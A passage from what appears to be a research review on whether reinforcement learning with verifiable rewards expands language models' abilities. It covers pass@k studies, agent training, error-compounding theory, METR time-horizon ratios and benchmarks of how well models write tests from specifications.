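| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards.

The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems at least once, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In a published range of about 50 contest programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which was not among the 23 that its starting model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR concentrates a model's attempts on solutions it could already produce and somewhat reduces the variety of problems it can solve. By contrast, a model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts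 in their tests.

Two smaller checks from 2026 gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems when given 64 attempts at each, while the trained model solved 19. The paper reports that a planned longer training run was cancelled as a result, but notes that 30 problems are few and that a different training recipe might have done better.

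### Two errors that cancel

Pass@k for mathematics usually checks only the final answer, which a model with hundreds of attempts can reach by bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model solved.

But one of the solutions they print as correct has faulty arithmetic. The problem describes a town of 900 people, gives the number who own each of four things, and asks how many own all four. The 7-billion-parameter base model sets up an equation, gets a negative number of residents, rejects this as impossible and starts again. Its second try also fails. On the third, it returns to its first equation, but writes 1,924 for a sum that comes to 2,024 and 805 for one that comes to 905. The two errors cancel, so it gives the right answer, 73. The method is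 sound but the answer is right by luck, and pass@k counts it as a full success.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. It compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by RLVR, and the trained version stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but the result still depends on a fairly small model's ability to spot mistakes in difficult mathematics.

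Rewarding only the answer can also improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time, and 30% of a model's attempts are sound. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.49. In DeepSeek's algorithm, a sound attempt then has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.41)/0.49 = +1.0, and an unsound one −0.43. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. This holds as long as sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning, which could fail to be true for a programming task with weak tests.

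*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes a related objection, that numerical answers can be guessed. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The paper proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of attempts are correct. If that share is 10%, the trained model in the two-problem example solves one problem and the base model solves none.

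These objections weaken the case less in programming than in mathematics, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on programming benchmarks. But the base model's advantage there has little practical value unless somebody can pick the one good program out of hundreds.

### Does longer training help?

Another reply is that the trained models had not been trained enough. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep its attempts varied. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the set of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, but levelled off on others.

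Four of the ProRL researchers then joined a group that tested the claim with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never did, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model could. Most of the gains were outside mathematics. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version solved 96% of questions in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, the trained model kept its lead at every number of attempts tested.

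Some of the 175 losses may be questions that the base model had answered correctly by luck. Wu and colleagues found that training often makes a model's final answers less varied, and a model that makes a thousand different guesses is more likely to hit the right number than one that repeats the same wrong answer. Lucky guesses would not explain the losses in programming. Either way, the 48 gains are few compared with the roughly 2,400 questions that both models solved.

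*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why losses might outnumber gains. If one of eight practice attempts at a problem succeeds, the model's chance per attempt is probably around 1/8, and 256 attempts would then almost certainly include a success. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the model's approach. Only problems on which all eight attempts fail could add to the set the model can solve, and the model learns nothing from those under DeepSeek's algorithm.

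Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. They gave each failure a negative reward without comparing it with the other attempts, which pushed the model away from wrong approaches it had repeated. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They also found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, while a larger number stopped being solvable. A falling total can hide real gains, so Yue and colleagues' curves alone don't establish that RLVR never adds anything. Their lists of solved problems are better evidence because they would show gains even if the total fell, and they show almost none.

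The losses may also be less permanent than they look. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied the Countdown number puzzle and found that the trained model had mostly stopped choosing certain first steps. When the researchers supplied one of those steps, the model could still finish the solution. Changes aimed at the first step recovered up to 38% of the range of solutions without lowering pass@1. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems most at risk are those the base model rarely solved, because training may settle on a wrong approach before it samples the right one.

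### A hundred solutions from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a stronger model to help with problems where every attempt failed. They gave the model they were training 256 attempts at each practice problem to find those it solved rarely or never. The stronger model wrote solutions to a few of these, and the model in training learned to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on problems chosen to be difficult but not hopeless. They ran this cycle three times, with 20 to 43 written solutions in each round.

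Cai and colleagues report that pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. They also report that 226 of 538 problems that the starting models had never solved became solvable. That count is less convincing, because a problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts will go unsolved in 256 attempts 60% of the time, so some problems change status by luck. The count also disagrees with the paper's percentages, which imply that one Qwen model started with 53 unsolved problems, not the 86 in the count.

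A bigger worry is that some of the starting scores may be too low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge other models' mathematics. Yet at the start it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and 15% of an easier benchmark. An older model of similar size with no reasoning training scored 50% on that benchmark. The test most likely cut off the DeepSeek model's long answers before they were finished. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to give shorter answers.

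Even if the whole gain is real, reinforcement learning didn't produce it alone. Yue and colleagues had found that imitating a stronger model adds new solutions, and Cai and colleagues did not test a copy given only the teacher's solutions. The result from Cai and colleagues suggests that very little help may be enough, since no model received more than 103 solutions. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) also used a teacher to make such problems usable for training.

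### When success takes fifty steps

A base model has a fair chance of occasionally solving a short mathematics problem, but not of completing a long engineering task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must go right, and the base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It completes the task with probability 0.8^50, or about once in 70,000 attempts, so its pass@128 is 0.2%. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it completes the task 7.7% of the time, and its pass@128 is almost 100%.

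The model has learned no new steps and only does the old ones somewhat more reliably, but on a pass@k curve this looks like a new ability. For long tasks, whether we call it a new ability or better use of old knowledge therefore depends partly on whether we count steps or whole tasks. This calculation overstates the difficulty of real tasks, because an agent can notice a mistake and repair it, but that makes the habit of checking even more valuable.

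Yue and colleagues tested only models that answer in one turn, and suggested that training with repeated feedback might give a different result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five that the base model could not, and failed one that the base model had solved. On mathematics, which the model had not practised, it gained three questions and lost three.

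Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion, but a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about one time in five. Their comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. A copy trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 practice questions missed nine sequential questions that the reinforcement-learning copy solved, and solved only one that the reinforcement-learning copy missed.

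In November, Zhu, Jin and colleagues published *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a broader test covering programming with feedback, tool calls, database queries and a navigation game. The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. Extra attempts had also not let the starting model catch up in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with deeply nested functions.

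Zhu and colleagues then looked for the source of the advantage. They put a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version in identical situations partway through a task and compared their next moves. The trained version made the better move in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of situations in the game. But when they inserted a mistake just beforehand, the trained version made the better move about two-thirds of the time. After such a mistake, it finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. So the agent had mostly become better at recovering from errors.

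This recovery takes time. With a quarter of the usual number of turns, the trained model solved 29.2% of programming tasks in eight attempts, while the base model solved 34.0%. Training with a varying turn limit raised the score under the tight limit to 38.1% without lowering it under the full limit. Reinforcement learning is therefore unlikely to help much where the first action can't be undone, unless the training penalised the model for needing retries.

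Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost the same probability as its own, but assigned the agent's whole successful runs a vastly lower probability. This fits the fifty-step calculation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure for whole runs includes every word of the reasoning, and a base model could reach the same result in different words. Counting how often the base model finishes the task is a better test.

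These agents had at most 8 billion parameters, and their tasks took at most 70 turns. Still, the results fit Mehta and colleagues' finding that a much larger coding model often failed narrowly before training. A model that builds nearly all of a feature but never finishes it scores zero however many attempts it gets.

### What the base model already had

If reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of knowledge the base model already has, that knowledge must have come from pretraining. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for its source. The study estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from one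 question to the next. For mathematics, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type. These documents seldom contained the answers, but often showed a method, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line.

So a model can learn a procedure from text and apply it to new numbers before anyone trains it to reason. The study covered only short problems and a sample of the training data, so it can't show where a model learned to debug a large program. Ni and colleagues' tiny models support the general point, because they could not learn a combination that was missing from their pretraining.

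Base models also learn working habits. Without any reasoning training, the Qwen model that solved the problem about the town identified an impossible result and started again twice. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether such habits matter. They gave a Qwen and a Llama model of the same size the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, and Qwen improved far more. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and backed out of dead ends more often. When they trained Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, it caught up, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

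Krishnamurthy and colleagues later gave a reason why such habits spread during training. Their model had two arithmetic methods. As it learned which type of problem each method suited, the share of solutions using a method rose to match the share of practice problems suited to that method. By analogy, a model that already knows how to backtrack may do so more after training because its practice problems reward backtracking. This would also explain why the same training can work well on one base model and poorly on another.

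In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard benchmark rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often worked through problems by writing Python code, which helped it, and that training made it do so more often. Random rewards can't identify a good method, but the part of the algorithm that limits the size of each update tends to favour text the model was already likely to produce, so common habits such as writing code become more common.

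Later researchers attribute such gains partly to better formatting. Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response raised the base model's scores, so some of its answers had been marked wrong only because of their layout. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* likewise attributes most of the effect of short training to formatting. But another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with a grader that ignored format. The content of practice may therefore still matter, even though random rewards can also produce gains. Because they can, a Qwen model's improvement after practice on another kind of task is poor evidence of transfer unless a copy trained with random rewards improves less.

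### What "without task-specific training" would mean

If Yue and colleagues' account holds for engineering, reasoning models learned the procedures for engineering tasks from manuals, textbooks and code, and reinforcement learning made them use those procedures more reliably. The common claim that they do this work "without task-specific training" would then be true only of the last stage of training. We would also expect them to do well on new instances of well-documented tasks, and worse in fields where engineers pass on their methods mainly by word of mouth.

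The phrase "tasks they were not trained on" means something stronger if training on other tasks lets a model complete jobs that its base model would almost never finish, even given a few hundred attempts. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest this can happen on tasks with feedback, although their agents had practised the same kinds of task. Even then, the model would need to know most of the individual steps already.

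Cai and colleagues' method would make the phrase misleading, because its hundred or so solutions are a tiny share of a model's training but are aimed at that model's weak points.

Researchers could test these possibilities on real engineering work by giving an untrained copy several hundred attempts at each task that only the trained copy solves. Kimi K2.7 Code would be a good candidate, because Mehta and colleagues have already identified such tasks. Occasional complete successes would favour Yue and colleagues' account. If there were none, they could start the untrained copy from halfway through the trained copy's successful runs. Success from there would mean the untrained copy could do the later steps but could not reliably reach them. Repeated failure would suggest training had taught the trained copy something the untrained copy lacked.

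## Theory: how written steps and checking make long tasks possible

A model that loses track halfway through a long task may still know how to do every step. Mathematical work on language models helps explain why long tasks are hard even for a model that can do each step, and why writing down the steps and checking them helps so much. However, this work describes idealised models and is weak evidence of what any real model has learned.

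### Why a model needs to write things down

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and each layer works on all the tokens at once. It can therefore do a lot of work in parallel, but when each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in a single pass.

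Suppose five cables are plugged into five sockets, and a technician follows a list of instructions that each swap two cables. A model that immediately answers where every cable ends up has to combine the whole list inside its layers. If it writes out the arrangement after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time. Its written text goes back in as input, so the layers run again with the earlier results available. In a model with 60 layers, writing 1,000 tokens allows a chain of up to 60,000 layer computations, compared with 60 for an immediate answer.

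*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many intermediate tokens it writes. For an input of n tokens, a transformer that writes only about log n intermediate tokens can do little more than one that answers at once. If the number is proportional to n, it can follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the 120 possible arrangements of the cables. If the number grows as a power of n, such as n² or n³, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a power of n (polynomial time).

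*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer that writes T steps can carry out any calculation that takes T elementary logic operations. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems like the one with the cables, and the transformers with few layers did much better when they wrote out the steps.

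Both results assume a fixed number of layers and limited precision for the numbers inside the model. Merrill and Sabharwal also alter the standard architecture slightly. Their claim that an immediate answer can't solve the cable problem for lists of every length depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Even if the claim holds, a deep model could handle quite a long list without writing anything. It could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes only six rounds for a list of 64. The limit is more serious where nobody knows a shortcut like this, for example when a calculation repeatedly squares a number and keeps only the remainder each time. Debugging is similar, because the result of the second test run depends on the fix that followed the first.

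A model may also fail to learn a procedure that it can express. The proofs use weights chosen by hand and don't show that training would find them. Ni and colleagues' tiny models learned to combine string operations when pretraining included some examples of combinations, so they were able to express them. Without such examples, reinforcement learning never taught them to combine the operations.

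An engineering agent can also hand sequential work to a program. A simulation may take a million dependent steps, but the model only has to write the command that starts it and read the result.

### What errors cost over a hundred steps

Writing out more steps also gives a model more chances to go wrong. If a job has n steps, all of which must be right, and each goes wrong with probability e independently of the others, then

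P(success) = (1 − e)^n

At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step job succeeds 0.99^100 = 37% of the time. Now suppose that checks catch and repair a share c of the errors. Only e × (1 − c) of the steps then leave a lasting error, so

P(success) = (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

If the checks repair nine errors in ten, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the same 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time (0.999^100).

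| Steps | No checks | Checks that repair nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Such checks let the model do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. To get the same effect without them, training would have to cut the model's own error rate from 1% to 0.1%.

The timing of the check also matters. If a perfect check ran only at the end of a 1,000-step job and the model started again whenever the work failed the check, it would need about 23,000 attempts on average. If the same check ran after every step and the model redid only the steps that failed, it would finish in about 1,010 steps. Real jobs fall somewhere between these extremes, but a model that runs its tests after each change has far less to redo than one that leaves them to the end.

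Tests and tool output are particularly useful because they don't depend on the model's own reasoning. A model that rereads its reasoning may repeat a mistake instead of catching it, but a compiler error or a simulated temperature that climbs out of range can still reveal the error. This fits how Claude Opus 4.8's results in SimuVerity collapsed when it could no longer run its designs.

### Correlated errors and wrong checks

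Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model does 100 jobs of 100 steps each and gets 1% of all the steps wrong. About 37 jobs succeed if the errors fall at random, but 99 succeed if the errors all fall in one job that the model misunderstood from the start. When errors cluster, a model's first attempts succeed more often than the formula predicts, but retrying a failed job is less likely to work.

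METR found that GPT-5 either passed all six attempts or failed all six on about two-thirds of the tasks near its time horizon. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, all six would have agreed on only one task in 32. Running GPT-5 again would therefore have wasted money on many of the tasks it failed. On those tasks it needed something different, such as a missing fact or a better tool.

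Clustering also weakens checks that the model writes itself, because those tests may contain the same misunderstanding that caused the error. The test that Kimi K2.7 Code wrote for its physics solver had this fault. Suppose 10% of jobs begin with a misreading that no check will reveal. Even if the other jobs succeed 90% of the time, the overall success rate is 81%, and running the same tests more often won't raise it.

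A check can also reject correct work, and the model may then introduce an error while trying to fix it. Suppose the checks still repair nine errors in ten but also reject 5% of correct steps, and one in ten of the unnecessary repairs introduces a lasting error. The error rate per step rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, and success on the 100-step job falls from 90% to 55%. That is still better than having no checks, but most of the benefit is lost.

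### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's data. METR estimates a model's chance of success from how long a task takes a person, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

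P(success) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

Here t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Success may fall this way because a task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the task. On this view, agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

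The model has one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon is enough to predict the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 of the 50% horizon, or about a third. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

METR's published pairs of horizons give lower ratios. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's paper, and those for o3 and GPT-5 from a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, which relays METR's report. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from a correction METR published in March 2026.

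| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 51 min |

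(The first four pairs use METR's original tasks. Some of the 50% figures changed when METR (2026) enlarged the set.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close enough to the prediction for noise to explain the difference, as Ord pointed out, but the two Opus models are not. One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. By February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had accepted this view because of a new analysis of METR's data, which added one more adjustable number, k:

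P(success) = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls during the task when k is below 1. Estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.322^(1/0.6) = 0.15. For people, k is about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks. In METR's data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, but the human curve also mixes people of different ability, which alone would make it fall more slowly.

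Mixing tasks has a similar effect on the curves for agents, as Ord noted in the original paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of eight hours, the other half have a half-life of 30 minutes, and the failure rate stays constant during each task. Averaged over both kinds, the 80% horizon is 20 minutes and the 50% horizon is 91 minutes, almost exactly the same as o3's. The low ratios therefore don't establish that agents get more reliable as they work. GPT-5's failures clustered strongly by task, so differences between tasks probably explain a good part of the mismatch.

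Some of it also comes from METR's curve fitting, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this change could only raise the model's success rate, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

Errors in the human times also lower the 80% horizon, because some tasks labelled as short are actually long. After METR corrected for this, four versions of the curve gave Opus 4.6 ratios between 0.17 and 0.20. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain. The correction suggests that much of the drop to 0.1 comes from measurement error, but the corrected ratios are still well below a third.

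The ratio matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to delegate. If it is a third, a model with the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported would succeed 80% of the time on jobs of about nine hours. If it is a tenth, the model would reach that success rate only on jobs of under three hours.

Horizons at higher levels of reliability are even harder to estimate. Ord found that the revised model gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and both fit the data about equally well. For a model with a two-hour 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of 1 minute 44 seconds, while k = 0.6 implies six seconds. Neither estimate is reliable enough to use in deciding which jobs can go unchecked.

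### Why practice on single steps leaves gaps

Measured in steps or minutes, reliability depends on which situations a model meets. He and colleagues used this to explain why copies of a model that had practised single list operations did badly on sequences of them. They proved that

P(the job fails) ≤ C × ε

where ε is the model's average error rate in single-step practice. The coverage factor, C, measures how well that practice matches the job. To find it, take each situation that can arise in a job that has gone right so far, and divide how often it comes up per job by its share of the practice. C is the largest of these ratios.

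For a ten-step job, C is at least 10, and it equals 10 only if the practice examples contain every situation in the same proportions as the job. In that case, a model with a 1% error rate on the practice examples fails the job at most 10% of the time. If one situation comes up once in every job but makes up only one in 1,000 practice examples, C is at least 1,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The model could fail every job by always getting that situation wrong, which would add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate on the practice examples.

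He and colleagues give the example of a model that inserts the numbers 1 to 100 in order into an empty list and makes a mistake only on the last insertion. It is 99% reliable when tested on each insertion separately, but it never completes the job. At the same 99% reliability, a model would complete 37% of jobs if its errors were independent, and 99% if they all fell in one job in 100. Single-step reliability is therefore a poor guide to success on long jobs unless we also know where the errors fall.

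Switching between skills makes coverage worse, because a deletion may apply to a list that an insertion has just produced, and practice on separate operations may seldom include such lists. When two branches are open, the model also has to choose which to continue, and single-step practice never includes that choice. The bound then doesn't apply, so a model with perfect single-step accuracy could still fail every job.

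Practice on whole jobs prepares a model for single steps more easily. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the job, a model that fails 5% of jobs can get at most 5% of first steps wrong. This limit doesn't hold if the model can repair the mistake, as an agent with tests often can. It also applies only to operations that can come first.

The proof assumes that a step is no harder for a real model in the middle of a long job than on its own, a generous assumption that He and colleagues acknowledge. The result is an upper limit on failure, so it shows that practising single steps isn't guaranteed to be enough, but not that it must fail.

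The bound considers only the steps up to the first mistake. After that, a model is in a situation that correct solutions don't contain, so one that has only imitated correct solutions has had no practice at recovering. During reinforcement learning, a model also encounters the situations its own mistakes create. This may be why He and colleagues found that reinforcement learning held up better than imitation on problems longer than those in training. It would also explain why Zhu and colleagues' trained agents were mostly better at recovering from errors.

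### Too many combinations to learn one by one

If practice has to cover the situations in each job, there will be too many possible jobs to cover. With 20 skills, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five (20⁵) and about 10 trillion of ten. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 88,000 problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that no model can learn every combination separately.

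Reusing skills takes far less data. A model that needed 1,000 examples of each of the 20 skills could learn them all from 20,000. It would also have to learn to pass results from one skill to another, but there are only 400 ordered pairs of skills. If the difficulty of a step depended only on the skill before it, practice on pairs would be enough for chains of any length. That could explain why Yuan and colleagues' model improved on three and four nested functions after practising on two. The assumption often fails in real work, because an early design choice can cause problems many steps later.

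This argument implies that a model which can handle most combinations must be reusing something, but not that any particular model can handle them. Engineers also use only a small share of the possible combinations, and many of the common ones may have been in a model's pretraining data.

Seeing examples of the separate skills can even make models worse at combining them. Liu and colleagues asked 12 open models to perform two word operations together, replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order. The prompts included examples of each operation alone and of both together. Extra examples of the combination helped, but extra examples of the separate operations usually hurt. When the number of separate examples rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of Llama-13B fell by 7.5%. The models often did just one of the two operations, apparently because they matched the question to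 the wrong example.

Adding written intermediate steps to the combined examples did not reliably fix this. Rewriting each single-operation example as a combined one with a step marked as missing, which showed where the operation belonged, helped more. Most of these models are old and weak by current standards, and they were learning from a prompt, not from training. But the result is consistent with the difference between expressing a procedure and learning it, since written steps are useful only if the model puts the right operation in each one.

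### What is missing for a new field

None of this guarantees that a model trained on software can design a battery system. The results on expressive power show that some set of weights could carry out the procedure, but not that the model has them. The bound from He and colleagues requires the model to have met every situation in the job at least sometimes during practice. If a new field calls for a step the model has never practised, that condition fails and C is infinite. Some of the theory that He and colleagues cite proves that models can generalise to new combinations if their training is diverse enough, but it covers only supervised training or tightly controlled settings. Other work they cite finds that coverage alone is not always enough.

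The compounding formula applies to any field, but someone has to measure its inputs there. An engineering firm could estimate how many errors its checks catch by planting 50 faults in old designs. If the checks caught 45, the true rate would probably lie between 78% and 97%. For a 100-step job with 99% reliability per step before checking, the success rate would then be between 80% and 97%. Even this range could be too optimistic, because engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, and the model may make others in an unfamiliar field.

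## Tasks without an automatic check: finding requirements, writing tests and judging results

In nearly every experiment so far, someone had decided in advance what counted as a correct result and written a program to check for it. Engineers make many of those decisions themselves. They find out what a customer needs, work out which faults would matter, write tests for them and judge whether a design is good enough. RLVR can't reward this work directly, because the check has to exist before training starts. A model that has learned to pass other people's tests may be no better at writing its own, so these tasks provide separate evidence of how far the training generalises.

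Ordinary benchmarks don't test whether a model can find requirements, write tests or judge results. *SpecBench* (2026) points out that tests in the style of SWE-bench assume a "perfect specification", precise enough for a program to decide whether a change meets it. Researchers have since begun to study the missing tasks, and they can grade some of them automatically, for example by planting faults in a program and counting how many a model's tests catch. For others, such as designing a new evaluation, they still need people's opinions.

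### A test that passes and misses the fault

Suppose a tank's alarm must sound when the temperature reaches 90 degrees, but the programmer has written the condition as "above 90". A model writes two tests. One checks that the alarm sounds at 95 degrees, and the other checks that it stays silent at 60. Both pass, and together they run every line of the program, so their coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is 100%. But neither test reveals that the alarm stays silent at exactly 90 degrees. Exposing the fault takes a fail-to-pass test, such as one at 90 degrees, which would fail on this program and pass once somebody corrected the condition.

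*SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026) measured all of this on 100 tasks from 78 open-source Python projects, each with several recorded defects. Agents had to work from the functional requirements and decide for themselves what to test, whereas earlier benchmarks usually gave them a bug report, a list of files or a place to start testing. Across seven leading agents, 91.47% of the tests were valid (they passed on the correct code), and the tests covered 80.48% of the relevant code. But the agents scored only 26.36% on the fail-to-pass measure, so high validity and coverage did not show that the software was well tested.

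Zhang also had the agents locate defects by running the code. The agents identified 78.11% of the faulty files but only 51.29% of the faulty functions. Writing their own tests, rather than using only those already in the project, raised these figures by about 5 and 3 percentage points respectively.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) notes that a test scenario may pass even when none of its steps contain code. A model's test may also run the same lines of code as a developer's test without checking the outcome.

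The pattern is similar in chip design, where engineers spend much effort finding faults before manufacture. One setup in *DVBench* (2026) would score 100% if its test code only had to compile, and 94.74% if it only had to run properly on the correct design. It did worse when the whole test environment also had to catch planted faults. In *HWRE-Bench* (2026), agents audited somebody else's hardware design. Of 29 failed audits, 26 missed at least one of ten hidden faults, while only four wrongly rejected the correct design.

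On a repair task in *HWRE-Bench*, all ten imperfect runs missed one or both of the same two defects, and no run missed any other. Both defects could be deduced from the specification, but random probing rarely triggered them. Running the agent again would probably have found the same easy defects rather than these two.

### Building a program is easier than testing it

A model might write weak tests because it misunderstands the requirements. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility by having agents write programs and tests as separate jobs from the same specifications. The benchmark covers 165 applications, with a typical specification of about 5,600 words. For each application, the researchers made an average of 74 faulty versions, each breaking a single requirement.

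| Model | Planted faults that its tests caught | Share of its tests that were valid | Reference tests that its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

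The stronger models understood the specifications well enough to build programs from them that passed about nine in ten of the reference tests. Letting agents run the correct program while they wrote their tests did not improve the scores, which also suggests that designing the tests is the hard part.

In one example, a command had to accept several file paths, but the faulty version ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one path and missed the fault, while Opus 5 tested it with two and caught it. Kimi K2.7 Code had made a similar mistake when it tested only the kind of function it had already built.

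Some of the weakness comes from limited effort. Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain. When Egashira and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest they tried, its score rose from 31.3% to 46.5%, and the cost per application rose from $0.45 to $2.40. But Opus 5 wrote almost as many tests as the reference suites contain and still missed 44.5% of the faults, so the number of tests doesn't fully explain the weakness.

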